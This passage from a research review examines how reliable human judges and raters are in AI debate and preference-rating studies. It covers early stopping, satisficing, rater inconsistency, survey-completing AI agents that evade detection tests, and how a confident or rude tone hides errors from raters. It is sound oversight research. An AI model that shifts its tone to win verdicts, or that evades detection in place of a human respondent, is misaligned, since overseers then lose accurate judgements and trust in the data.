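where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is certain and right straight away scores 0, which is the maximum. One who says 50-50 scores −1, and one who gives the correct answer only a 5% chance scores −4.3. Judges get the best average by reporting exactly what they believe, because exaggerating costs more when they are wrong than it gains when they are right.

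If a judge is honestly $q$ sure of one answer, her expected score before the penalty is

$$q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

This comes to −0.469 at 90%, −0.402 at 92% and −0.286 at 95%. A round that takes her from 90% to 92% raises it by 0.067, slightly more than the 0.05 penalty for that round. The researchers set the penalty with this calculation in mind. They expected judges to continue until they were either very confident or fairly sure that another round would be useless.

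Judges often stopped sooner. The researchers suggest that one reason may be the effort each extra round took, which the score didn't count. Suppose the effort of another round feels as bad to a judge as losing 0.15 points. A round that would take her from 90% to 95% gains her 0.183 points, but it now feels like losing 0.20 in total, so she stops.

By stopping early, the judge gives up a chance to find out that she is wrong. If she is honestly 90% sure of an answer, she can't count on being 95% sure of it after the next round, because then she should be 95% sure already. The calculation assumes that the next round will leave her 95% sure of one of the two answers, and about one time in 18 it will be the one she now thinks is wrong.

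Nobody measured effort in this experiment, so the 0.15 is only an illustration and the explanation is a guess. But the official penalty for another round can't explain why the judge stopped at 70%. The expected score at 70% is −0.881, and a round that made the judge just 75% sure would have raised it by 0.07, more than the penalty. The judge may have found another round tiresome, but said the debaters had nothing more to offer.

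### Judges who think they know

Even judges who are alert and willing to keep reading can stop too early because they are overconfident. When judges put 95% or more on an answer in a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time. A judge who reports 95% and believes it expects that being told the answer would improve her score by only 0.286 on average. If she is in fact right 88% of the time, her expected score is −0.584, so she has about twice as much to gain as she thinks.

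The pilot trials support this explanation. The researchers first tried debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. These often ended too early as well, because the honest debater, who had read the whole story, overestimated how strong the case already looked. The researchers compare this to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining not knowing something you know. The judge's tiredness didn't cause these early endings, because the debaters decided when to stop.

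The two explanations call for different remedies. Judges who stop because reading is a chore are withdrawing, and a larger reward for being right might keep them going. Overconfident judges don't think they are giving anything up, so they need practice with feedback on how often they are right when they feel sure. If effort is the cause, judges who are equally confident should stop sooner late in a long sitting or after a long transcript than when they are fresh. Overconfidence alone wouldn't produce that pattern. This experiment was not a good test for it, because judges fitted their turns around other work over several months.

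The judges also differed a great deal in accuracy. The two best judged 36 human debates between them and got every one right, while the others were wrong in about one debate in five. Many of the mistakes were therefore probably avoidable, although 36 debates is too few to be sure that these two were really that accurate.

### When stopping early makes sense

Judges are sometimes right to stop early. A judge who answered 50-50 at the start and then stopped would have scored −1 every time. That is better than the average score in human consultancy (−1.24), AI debate (−1.20) and AI consultancy (−1.16), though worse than the average in human debate (−0.89).

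Judges who were right 74% to 80% of the time still scored worse than a coin flip because the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily and deducts points for each round. Even a judge who was right in 74% of consultancies and always reported exactly 74% confidence would score −0.83 before the round penalty and about −1.03 after four rounds.

The group discussed such problems in regular feedback sessions. Their advice included considering ending an AI debate with low confidence if the debaters weren't providing much information, and that judges and debaters should hide their frustration. GPT-4's repetition gave judges good reason to stop, since 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters. In the AI version of the debate about the Cubans, the judge asked for evidence twice, got much the same answers, wrote "circular at this point" and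 ended the debate with 65% confidence in the correct answer.

The choice that maximizes a judge's score may not be best for whoever uses the verdict. A developer training a model would much rather have a verdict that is right 74% of the time than a coin flip, and might gladly run four rounds to get it. Michael and colleagues included the penalty to learn how well debate works when a judge's time and attention are limited. Their 84% accuracy therefore comes from judges who had a reason to hurry, and some early stopping was part of the design.

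Continuing did help the judge in one of their consultancies. The question was why people in a story agree to have their bodies altered for life on other planets, and the consultant wrongly argued that they wanted superhuman powers. After five answers the judge was 75% convinced, but apologised for "dragging this on" and asked the consultant to fill in a gap between two earlier quotations. The missing passage described a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by undergoing the change, and the judge eventually chose the correct answer. The researchers note that this was unusual for a consultancy. Under the leaderboard's scoring, a judge who expected the usual outcome would have been wise to stop long before the sixth answer.

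Money played little part in judges' decisions to stop early. They earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, so another round cost them nothing and, if anything, earned them slightly more. But this also meant that their only rewards for getting the answer right were pride and a place on the leaderboard.

### Debates with one or two turns

A judge who stops after the opening statements has in effect turned the debate into a single-turn one. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested that format in an earlier experiment, with 194 Mechanical Turk workers as judges answering questions about similar stories. This time the judges could look at the story, but only for 90 seconds. Some saw nothing else, some also saw short extracts chosen by the debaters, and some saw the extracts together with one argument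 for each answer. The extracts made the judges more accurate. Adding the arguments brought no further improvement, and accuracy was highest with the extracts alone.

Most workers answered before their 90 seconds ran out. The median time was 57 seconds for workers who saw the arguments and 54 seconds for those who saw only the extracts. Either the arguments took hardly any time to read or many workers didn't read them. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had decided to ignore the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading. That fits the definition of withdrawal, but it may have been sensible, since they were no less accurate than the workers who read the arguments.

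The pay also rewarded speed. Workers got $0.15 per question, plus $0.40 if they were right. At those rates, someone who spends a minute on each question and is right 65% of the time earns $24.60 an hour, while someone who spends a minute and a half and is always right earns $22. Whether or not workers made this calculation, reading more carefully would have lowered their hourly earnings as long as there were more questions to answer.

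It is less clear that more reading would have helped. Workers who spent longer on average were no more accurate, though slow readers may need more time to reach the same result. In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues tried time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and the choice of limit made little difference to accuracy when workers had the arguments. Few workers seem to have been outright careless, since only 6.2% lost access to the task for failing the easy test questions hidden among the real ones.

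Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, because the two arguments had never answered each other. They kept the better half of a pool of 32 freelance judges, gave them up to five minutes for each judgement and let them abstain. Judges who read both rounds of argument were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. Judges who saw only the story and extracts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

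These judges rarely abstained, and several said in a survey that they didn't like to appear indecisive or thought that their job was to pick a side. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid off for anyone less than 75% sure, where the threshold had been 60%, and told the judges that abstaining was much better than being wrong. Among judges who had read both rounds, abstentions rose from 7.1% to 22.0% and wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3%. Correct answers also fell, from 72.2% to 64.7%. Some of the change may be due to practice, because the new bonuses came later. But it suggests that a judge's willingness to commit depends partly on the penalty for mistakes, as the scoring rule of Michael and colleagues assumes.

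### Why the longer debates worked

Michael and colleagues offer three reasons why debate helped in their experiment and not in these two. Their debates had no fixed end, so a debater could never be sure that a lie would go unanswered. Their judges could also ask questions, and had to rely on the debate because they couldn't see the story. People who can skim the story for 90 seconds may learn more from that than from the arguments.

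A later experiment suggests that hiding the story from judges matters most. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid science-fiction stories from their human judges, but used AI debaters and fixed every debate at three rounds. Judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Judges who could question the debaters between rounds did no better than those who read a finished transcript. Debate can therefore work even when its length is fixed and judges can't question the debaters.

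That counts slightly against the idea that the right to continue keeps debaters honest. It doesn't show that stopping early is harmless, because these judges had all three rounds available. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because that was the fewest that let a debater criticise its opponent in round two and defend itself in round three.

In the same study, however, AI judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, and a weaker model, GPT-3.5, got significantly worse after the second. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise reports that an AI judge was equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates. If the same is true of people, the six judges who stopped after one round may have lost very little accuracy. But people may well differ, since one of GPT-3.5's problems was that it couldn't weigh up a longer exchange.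 Settling this would require randomly assigning human judges to read one, two or three rounds of the same debates.

### Fixed lengths and skimming

Recent experiments with human judges tend to fix the length in advance. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, a limit meant to hold people's attention. Their 507 participants, across five versions of the experiment, answered questions about subjects such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Those who judged an ordinary debate saw only one, so they had no time to grow tired. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy made no significant difference.

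That is far below the 88% in the study by Khan and colleagues, but attention is only one possible reason. Carro and colleagues made sure that about half their participants started with a false belief about the subject, and their debaters had no verified quotations to show. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts best, which probably removed anyone inclined to skim. Few of those 21 can have dropped out later, because the researchers collected 953 of the 987 judgements they would have had if every judge had finished the 47 questions assigned over four weeks.

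A fixed length stops a judge from ending the debate early, but it doesn't make her read to the end. If she has made up her mind after round one, she can scroll to the bottom and vote, and the data will still show a complete three-round debate. In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges had ample time on average to read the whole transcript. They spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each, and a 900-word transcript takes under four minutes to read at an ordinary 250 words a minute. However, some of the nine minutes went on asking questions and writing explanations.

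Raters in a related task were much quicker. For *Pander Score* (2026), people rated AI answers for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They finished 71% of ratings faster than someone could read the text at 250 words a minute, and only 45% of the raters passed both attention checks. On one scale, the median item was 340 words long and the median rater spent 49 seconds on it. At that speed, a judge would finish a 900-word debate in just over two minutes.

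## How often do paid raters answer without doing the work?

Survey researchers have an explanation for this hurrying. Answering a question properly means understanding it, recalling relevant information, weighing it and choosing the option that fits. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed that when these steps take real effort, many people satisfice, which means they settle for a good enough answer. Some go through the steps carelessly, and others skip them altogether.

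Satisficers may pick the first option that seems acceptable, agree with whatever statement they are shown, give every item in a list the same score, or choose at random. All of these except random choice can cause systematic error. For example, if raters take the first acceptable answer of two, they will favour whichever one the screen shows first. Shuffling the order turns that bias into random error, but it doesn't recover the judgements the raters skipped.

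### Catching careless answers

YouGov's *Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?* lists speeding, failing attention checks and "straight-lining" (choosing the same response many times in a row) among the usual signs of satisficing. An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it will get right. Some look like ordinary survey questions but contain an instruction to ignore the options and do something else. Researchers can also ask the same question twice and compare the answers.

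Eight of 108 paid raters failed at least one attention check in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which used a task close to AI rating. The researchers paid people on the recruitment platform Prolific $15 an hour to score 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The median session took 65 minutes. The requests included three checks, each an instruction to give a score in a certain range, such as 40 to 60. The researchers excluded the eight people who failed.

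A person clicking at random would pass all three such checks less than 1% of the time, but the checks are much weaker against partial withdrawal. Someone who reads half the requests and clicks at random on the rest would pass all three about 22% of the time, and someone who clicks at random on only one request in ten would pass 78% of the time. So the 7% who failed are probably only some of the people who skipped part of the work.

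Failure rates vary widely in other studies, from 6.2% of Parrish and colleagues' Mechanical Turk judges to more than half the raters in the sycophancy study. CloudResearch, which sells tools for detecting bad data, reported that 18% to 32% of respondents on three common platforms were problematic or fraudulent.

Some of this variation may come from the checks themselves. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran 12 tests for AI respondents on 211 people who took the survey in person. More than 16% of these people failed some of the tests, so those tests would overstate cheating on any platform. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an extreme case from 2022, when Webb and Tangney concluded that less than 3% of the responses to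 their questionnaire came from humans. Later papers attributed most of the bad responses to people.

### Raters who have no opinion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that calling someone a satisficer often wrongly implies that she could have given a better answer by trying harder, since people also answer questions on which they have no opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The paper cites a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times had little to do with each other.

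Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types, ranging from no signal to a strong signal. They illustrate the types with PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, in which some people scored the same exchange more than once. In 44 cases, a person's scores for the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points.

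| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example, with one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A misread task or a faulty question | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
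| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a remark about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 |

They propose telling the types apart by asking raters again under slightly different conditions. If a score changes when the same item comes back later, the rater may have had no opinion. If it changes with the wording, the rater may have formed an opinion on the spot, and if it changes with the order of the options, the rater may be satisficing. They also suggest checking whether a rater's scores on related items are consistent. But none of these tests will detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative", because that rater's scores are consistent.

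It is unclear how common such gaps are in PRISM. In the main results, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) are inconsistent, but in an appendix robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) are.

The second dataset is PluriHarms, where nobody scored the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar requests worded differently. They found seven pairs and judged that the two requests in three of those pairs asked for the same thing. In 47 of 281 comparisons on these three pairs (16.7%), the rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

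These gaps sometimes cancelled out. About 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart on two questions about reverse-engineering software, yet the average scores were 48 and 49. On the reactor pair, 24% gave scores that far apart, and the average fell from 80 to 65. More raters would have fixed the problem with the software pair, but the drop on the reactor pair is a systematic error caused by the wording.

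In each of the other four pairs, a single researcher decided which request was worse. Raters reversed this order by more than 15 points in 31 of 392 comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to one that also asked for the cat's injuries and decline.

### Leaving out the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what inconsistency does to the group's verdict. They had three AI models sort the PluriHarms requests into 36 themes, such as privacy and harm to children, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five requests, they calculated

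$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of the rater's scores}}.$$

A value near 1 means the rater's scores on one theme vary about as much as those on a random mixture of requests. The researchers interpret a much lower value as a sign of stable views.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests and moves average scores by more than 13 points on the 100-point scale. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so the inconsistent raters were also more lenient.

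The details in their appendix suggest smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing the inconsistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To reach each verdict, they repeatedly drew five raters per request and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". When they drew only from the consistent half instead of from everyone, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed. Another 11 changed when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The two counts add up to 28 of 150, which is about the published 18.6%.

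A change in one verdict out of nine could still matter a great deal to a developer deciding what a model should refuse. Such changes would probably be less common in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests, for which a small shift in scores can change the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

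### Inconsistency and lack of effort

Ghafouri and colleagues considered the simpler explanation that their raters weren't paying attention. They argue against it because the inconsistency persisted among raters who passed the attention checks and depended on the wording and topic. The first argument is fairly weak, because the three checks in PluriHarms would miss most people who skipped a tenth of the requests. The second is not decisive either, since people who skim also react to wording. Someone who notices only "ignoring alarms" will give a different score from someone who notices only "boron levels".

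Their statistical model is better evidence that a few lazy raters didn't cause most of the inconsistency. Inconsistency varied more than four times as much between themes as between raters, and the raters' age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of it. If a few lazy people had been the main cause, the raters should have differed more from one another. But nearly everyone could still have skimmed a little, or skimmed more on tedious topics.

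The inconsistency measure can also make careful raters look inconsistent and careless ones look consistent. Li and colleagues generated requests at 11 levels of harm, so a careful rater should give widely different scores within a theme. A rater who reads closely might score five requests about child safety at 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95, and spread her scores about as widely on every other theme. Her inconsistency would be close to 1. Another rater might barely read the requests, giving 90 whenever he sees the word "child" and 20 whenever he sees something about money. His inconsistency would be close to 0.

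Random clicking could also explain some of the leniency. Raters who click at random have an inconsistency near 1 and an average score near 50, so they would seem both inconsistent and lenient if careful raters averaged well above 50.

The repeated exchanges in PRISM are better evidence of instability because the text was identical, although the earlier conversation may have differed. But Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases largely by content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and pleasantries as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about them. A rater who had stopped reading might also have scored "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. To distinguish a lack of opinion from a lack of effort, they would have needed at least the time each person spent on each item.

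### Passing the work to an AI

Raters can also withdraw by having a chatbot do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave Mechanical Turk workers a summarising task and estimated from their keystrokes and the style of their text that 33% to 46% had used AI. That was an early warning about a task that suits chatbots unusually well. Later studies have measured several kinds of delegation:

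| Study | What counted as AI use | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023 | AI help with writing a summary | – | 33–46% |
| Xu and Malkin, data from 2025 | Suspicious copying and pasting, or admitting AI use | 8% | 84% |
| Gordon and colleagues, 2026 | Software completing the survey by itself | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Failing any of five AI-detection tests | 6% | 41% |

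In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a five-minute survey about drones to around 50 people on each platform in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use when someone copied text out of the survey and pasted other text in, or pasted something into every open-ended answer. One attention check asked whom people would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, such as Alan Turing, compared with one of the other participants.

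The suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, against six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Screening out the fastest respondents would therefore have missed many of them. On a reading-comprehension question that current chatbots answered easily, 67% of the suspected users were correct, against 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin think that some people used AI for the written answers and then clicked carelessly through the rest. However, the percentages imply that 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, while nearly everyone else was on Prolific. Some of these differences may therefore be due to differences between the two groups of workers rather than to AI use.

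Older figures for Prolific are higher. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a survey from the summer of 2024 in which about a third of Prolific participants reported using AI for open-ended questions. In a pilot study in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, but people also copy and paste for innocent reasons.

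### Agents that take the whole survey

An AI agent can go further and complete a survey in the browser while its owner does something else. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that in 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built one that evaded detection 99.8% of the time. This made many researchers wonder how much of their data still came from people.

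Most careless answers probably come from people rather than AI agents, at least outside Mechanical Turk. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study led by Andrew Gordon, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents almost only on Mechanical Turk. Even there, the flagged responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of modern chatbots. Differences in quality between human respondents on different types of platform were several times larger than any effect of AI.

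Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, including Gordon. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check Prolific's detection tool, which the company hasn't released to them. In a trial, the tool correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and all 124 completed by humans.

Zhang and colleagues had no such tie to Prolific, and their results for it were also reassuring. They classified a response as possible AI if it failed any of their five best tests. On Prolific, 6.0% of responses did, compared with 2.4% from people surveyed in person. With only 200 Prolific respondents, that gap could be due to chance. On the other platforms, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 41%. The tests caught every fully autonomous agent except one, whose designer knew the tests in advance. That agent took more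 than 22 minutes to complete a survey that took people about eight, and it cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

Cost may not deter people for long. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents, including three built on freely available models that cost only electricity to run. No single check reliably caught all nine, although the agents' open-ended answers differed clearly from people's. The researchers hadn't tuned the agents to avoid detection.

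These studies all used surveys, and delegation may be harder to catch in preference ratings. The best test Zhang and colleagues found was based on how people type, and Rilla and colleagues found open-ended text the most revealing. A rater who only clicks on the better of two answers leaves neither kind of evidence. She also has less reason to consult a chatbot, because guessing is quicker than copying two long answers into another window. An agent that clicked for her would remove the need to copy anything.

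A verdict that a rater delegates to a chatbot can still be a good one. When Gordon and colleagues gave their survey to three chatbots, the chatbots beat the human respondents on nearly every measure of quality. But the developer has paid for a human opinion and got a model's, and raters who consult the same few models will tend to make the same mistakes. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns of "systematic, model-shaped distortions" in data that seem to come from people. The drone survey shows some sign of this. The suspected AI answers were much more alike than the others, and requests for personal data to be deleted were only about a third as common among them.

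### Pay, quotas and distressing material

Journalists have documented working conditions that could lead people into all these habits. In January 2023, TIME reported that Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI through the outsourcing company Sama took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. They read graphic descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such material, and they told TIME that the work had scarred them mentally. Sama ended the contract eight months early.

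The workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though Sama put the figure at 70. Some passages were more than 1,000 words long. At 250 a shift, a worker would have just over two minutes for each passage, about half the time most people need to read 1,000 words. At 70, they would have nearly eight minutes, so whether the quota forced people to skim depends on whose figure is right.

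That job was closer to content moderation than to comparing answers. In July 2023, Bloomberg reported on work more like preference rating. It said contractors who checked answers from Google's chatbot Bard earned as little as $14 an hour and sometimes had three minutes per answer. One of them had already written to the US Congress that the pace could make the product dangerous.

Neither report measured whether the labels were any worse as a result, and the few experiments that bear on the question tested much milder conditions. Hata and colleagues studied labellers who could stop whenever they liked. Xu and Malkin doubled the length of their Prolific survey from five minutes to ten at the same hourly rate, expecting tired or bored people to turn to AI more often. Suspected AI use was 2% in the longer version and 8% in the shorter one, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and even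 the longer version was far too short to show what happens over a nine-hour shift.

When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of people still seemed to be using AI. Useless answers also became common, with 29.4% of people giving replies such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. Without a chatbot, some of these workers may have made no effort.

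## Does a hostile or confident tone change the verdict?

Even a judge who reads every word may react partly to tone. This matters for oversight because an AI system can change its tone without changing its answer. If a ruder or more confident version of the same answer wins more often, the verdicts partly measure tone rather than quality.

### What an insult can do

When a debater insults its opponent's arithmetic, the judge may think less of the debater for being rude (backlash). She may think less of the opponent, whose arithmetic now looks suspect (damage), or she may get fed up with the quarrel and stop listening to either side (tuning out).

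A simple model shows how these combine. Let $e$ be the weight of the arguments for answer A, $k$ how closely the judge listens, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ how much she trusts each debater. Then

$$\log(\text{odds on A}) = k\,e + (s_A - s_B).$$

When debater A attacks, backlash lowers $s_A$ and damage lowers $s_B$. If the two effects are equally strong, the verdict stays the same, even though the judge now trusts both debaters less. So we can't predict who will win just from knowing that people dislike a rude debater. If the judge tunes out, $k$ falls instead. Suppose she trusts both debaters equally and close listening would leave her 80% sure of A (odds of 4 to 1). Listening half as closely leaves her 67% sure (2 to 1).

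### Reactance

People may also resist an argument because they feel pushed. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people value the freedom to make up their own minds and try to restore it when someone seems to threaten it. This response, called reactance, can lead them to do the opposite of what they were told, think up counter-arguments, or get angry with whoever is pushing them.

A debater can provoke reactance without insulting anyone. "Any careful reader will have to agree" is polite, but it pressures the judge to accept a conclusion, and she may start looking for reasons to reject it. An insult aimed at the opponent puts much less pressure on the judge, so any backlash against it is more likely to be dislike of bad manners. Deleting the insults from a debate would therefore not remove everything that causes reactance.

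### Rude arguments in politics

Most of the evidence on rudeness comes from online politics, a related setting, but one where the reader usually has no correct answer to find.

Researchers find a backlash against incivility when they ask people to rate the discussion itself. Popan, Coursey and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental Tests of the Effect of Incivility during Internet Political Discussion*, reported that incivility made political discussions seem much less rational to participants, who included liberals and conservatives. PsyPost's *Study highlights how incivility can backfire in online political discussions* describes three experiments by the same group, with 356 participants. People who saw a speaker as uncivil tended to see their reasoning as less logical, even when the arguments were strong. Some of that link may run the other way, since people are probably quicker to call someone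 rude when they already dislike the argument.

There is also some evidence that hostile comments do damage. In three survey experiments, readers who saw an abusive comment on a news story rated the story's author as less credible, whether the author was a man or a woman.

Written debates on Debate.org are closer to AI debate, because two people argue and readers vote on who did better. Among the 100 political debates with the most votes between 2007 and 2017, the people who started the debates tended to do better when they disagreed in softer words, such as "not agree", than in harsher ones, such as "debunk". This suggests that backlash outweighs damage. But the debaters chose their own tone, and the polite ones may have had better arguments.

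### The nasty effect

The best-known evidence for something like tuning out is an experiment in *The "Nasty Effect"* (Anderson, Brossard and colleagues, 2014). The researchers showed a representative sample of Americans a blog post about nanotechnology with either civil or rude reader comments. The Journal of Young Investigators' *Online "trolls" make readers sour toward science* reports that about 2,000 people took part and quotes one comment as "This article is 100 percent propaganda crapola."

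The rude comments pushed readers' opinions about the risks of nanotechnology further apart, depending on how religious they were and how much they already supported the technology. For example, highly religious readers were more likely than less religious ones to see it as risky after reading the comments. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people who find a discussion hostile fall back on their existing values instead of using the information in front of them. The researchers chose nanotechnology because most people knew little about it, and many debate judges also know little about the topics they judge.

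This result may not be very robust. Researchers in Zurich repeated the experiment with 162 people and added nuclear power as a second topic (*Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?*, 2020). They found the effect for nuclear power, where it depended on people's prior attitudes, but not for nanotechnology. However, about 80 people per topic is a very small sample. If half of them saw rude comments, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more between the two halves, and detecting that rudeness affects some people more than others takes an even larger sample.

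More studies have looked at trust. Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg (2022), in *The Effects of Political Incivility on Political Trust and Political Participation*, pooled 35 experimental studies and found that incivility lowered trust in politics by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.30). At that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen a civil exchange would be more trusting than one who had seen an uncivil exchange about 55% of the time. The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers found some signs of publication bias. Losing trust in politics is a bit like a judge losing patience with both debaters, but the finding doesn't show that people stopped following the arguments.

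### Rudeness and changes of opinion

In *Uncivil yet persuasive?*, Vargiu, Nai and Valli (2024) tested whether rudeness makes the same argument less persuasive. In Switzerland, 1,340 people read an online discussion about a controversial question, such as whether people accused of sexual crimes should have to prove their innocence. The arguments opened either rudely ("this is insane!!!") or respectfully ("I understand that people might have different views"), then continued in identical words. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 10 before and after reading. In a second experiment, about 1,800 Americans read three tweets by a fictional candidate, who either swore at other opinions or said he could respect them.

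The Americans rated the rude tweets as more uncivil by 1.5 standard deviations, a very large effect. But the two versions differed in persuasiveness by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Given the sample size, the true average effect is unlikely to be larger than about 0.13 in either direction. The Swiss experiment also found no overall difference in persuasiveness. Rudeness slightly weakened arguments that Swiss readers already agreed with (by 0.12 standard deviations), but this didn't happen in the American experiment.

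The rude tweets are also a fair test of reactance, the tendency to resist pressure, because they dismissed every other opinion as worthless. The rude version was about as persuasive as the polite one to readers who disagreed with the candidate, even though those readers should have felt pressured.

People could still react in opposite ways that average out to zero. As Vargiu and colleagues had predicted, Americans with strong populist attitudes were more persuaded by the rude version than other people were, but this pattern did not appear in Switzerland. They also found that disagreeable Americans responded better to rudeness. However, they tested eight personality traits in each country, separately for different kinds of message, so a few such results would turn up by chance.

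These results come from people who were paying attention. In Switzerland, 48% of the original participants failed an attention check and were dropped. A rude opening might influence people who skim more strongly, because it is the part they are most likely to read.

The findings on persuasion and on perceived logic can both hold because they measure different things. A reader may call a rude argument irrational and still move half a point towards its conclusion. A rater scoring the quality of an answer is doing something like assessing an argument's logic, while a judge deciding which answer is true is doing something more like deciding whether to accept its conclusion. If the political results carry over, rudeness should lower an AI system's preference ratings more than its chances of winning a debate.

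### Confidence and missed errors

Chatbots are seldom rude, but they often sound sure of themselves. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how a confident tone affects people who check AI answers for errors, a task very close to real oversight work. They told several language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid the instructions from the raters. One group of raters marked errors and another scored overall quality. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves.

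| Tone requested | Answers in which raters found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one | Raters' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

So the raters reported the fewest errors in the answers where the researchers found the most. The last column isn't exactly a detection rate, because the raters marked many more answers than the researchers did and some of the raters' reports may have been false alarms.

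The researchers' figures also come from few answers, with about 14 missed errors in 57 assertive answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 6 in 48 cautious ones. By a rough calculation, the difference between assertive and cautious answers is larger than chance would usually produce, but the difference between assertive and ordinary answers isn't. The experiment is therefore evidence that hedging makes people check more carefully, but weaker evidence that extra confidence makes them check less carefully. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may have made them easier to check.

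The raters had little time to check the answers. They got £0.60 for each pair and typically earned over £13 an hour, so they usually spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers and, according to the instructions, check the facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hurried raters may have used phrases like "I'm not sure" to decide what to check. If so, confident wording would be less misleading to raters with more time, but Hosking and colleagues didn't vary the time.

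Most raters were paying attention to the task. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers sometimes paired a normal answer with one written for a different question, and raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors in the misplaced answers, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the question. Once people decide an answer is bad, they seem to expect other faults in it. A judge who takes offence at a debater's tone could make the same mistake.

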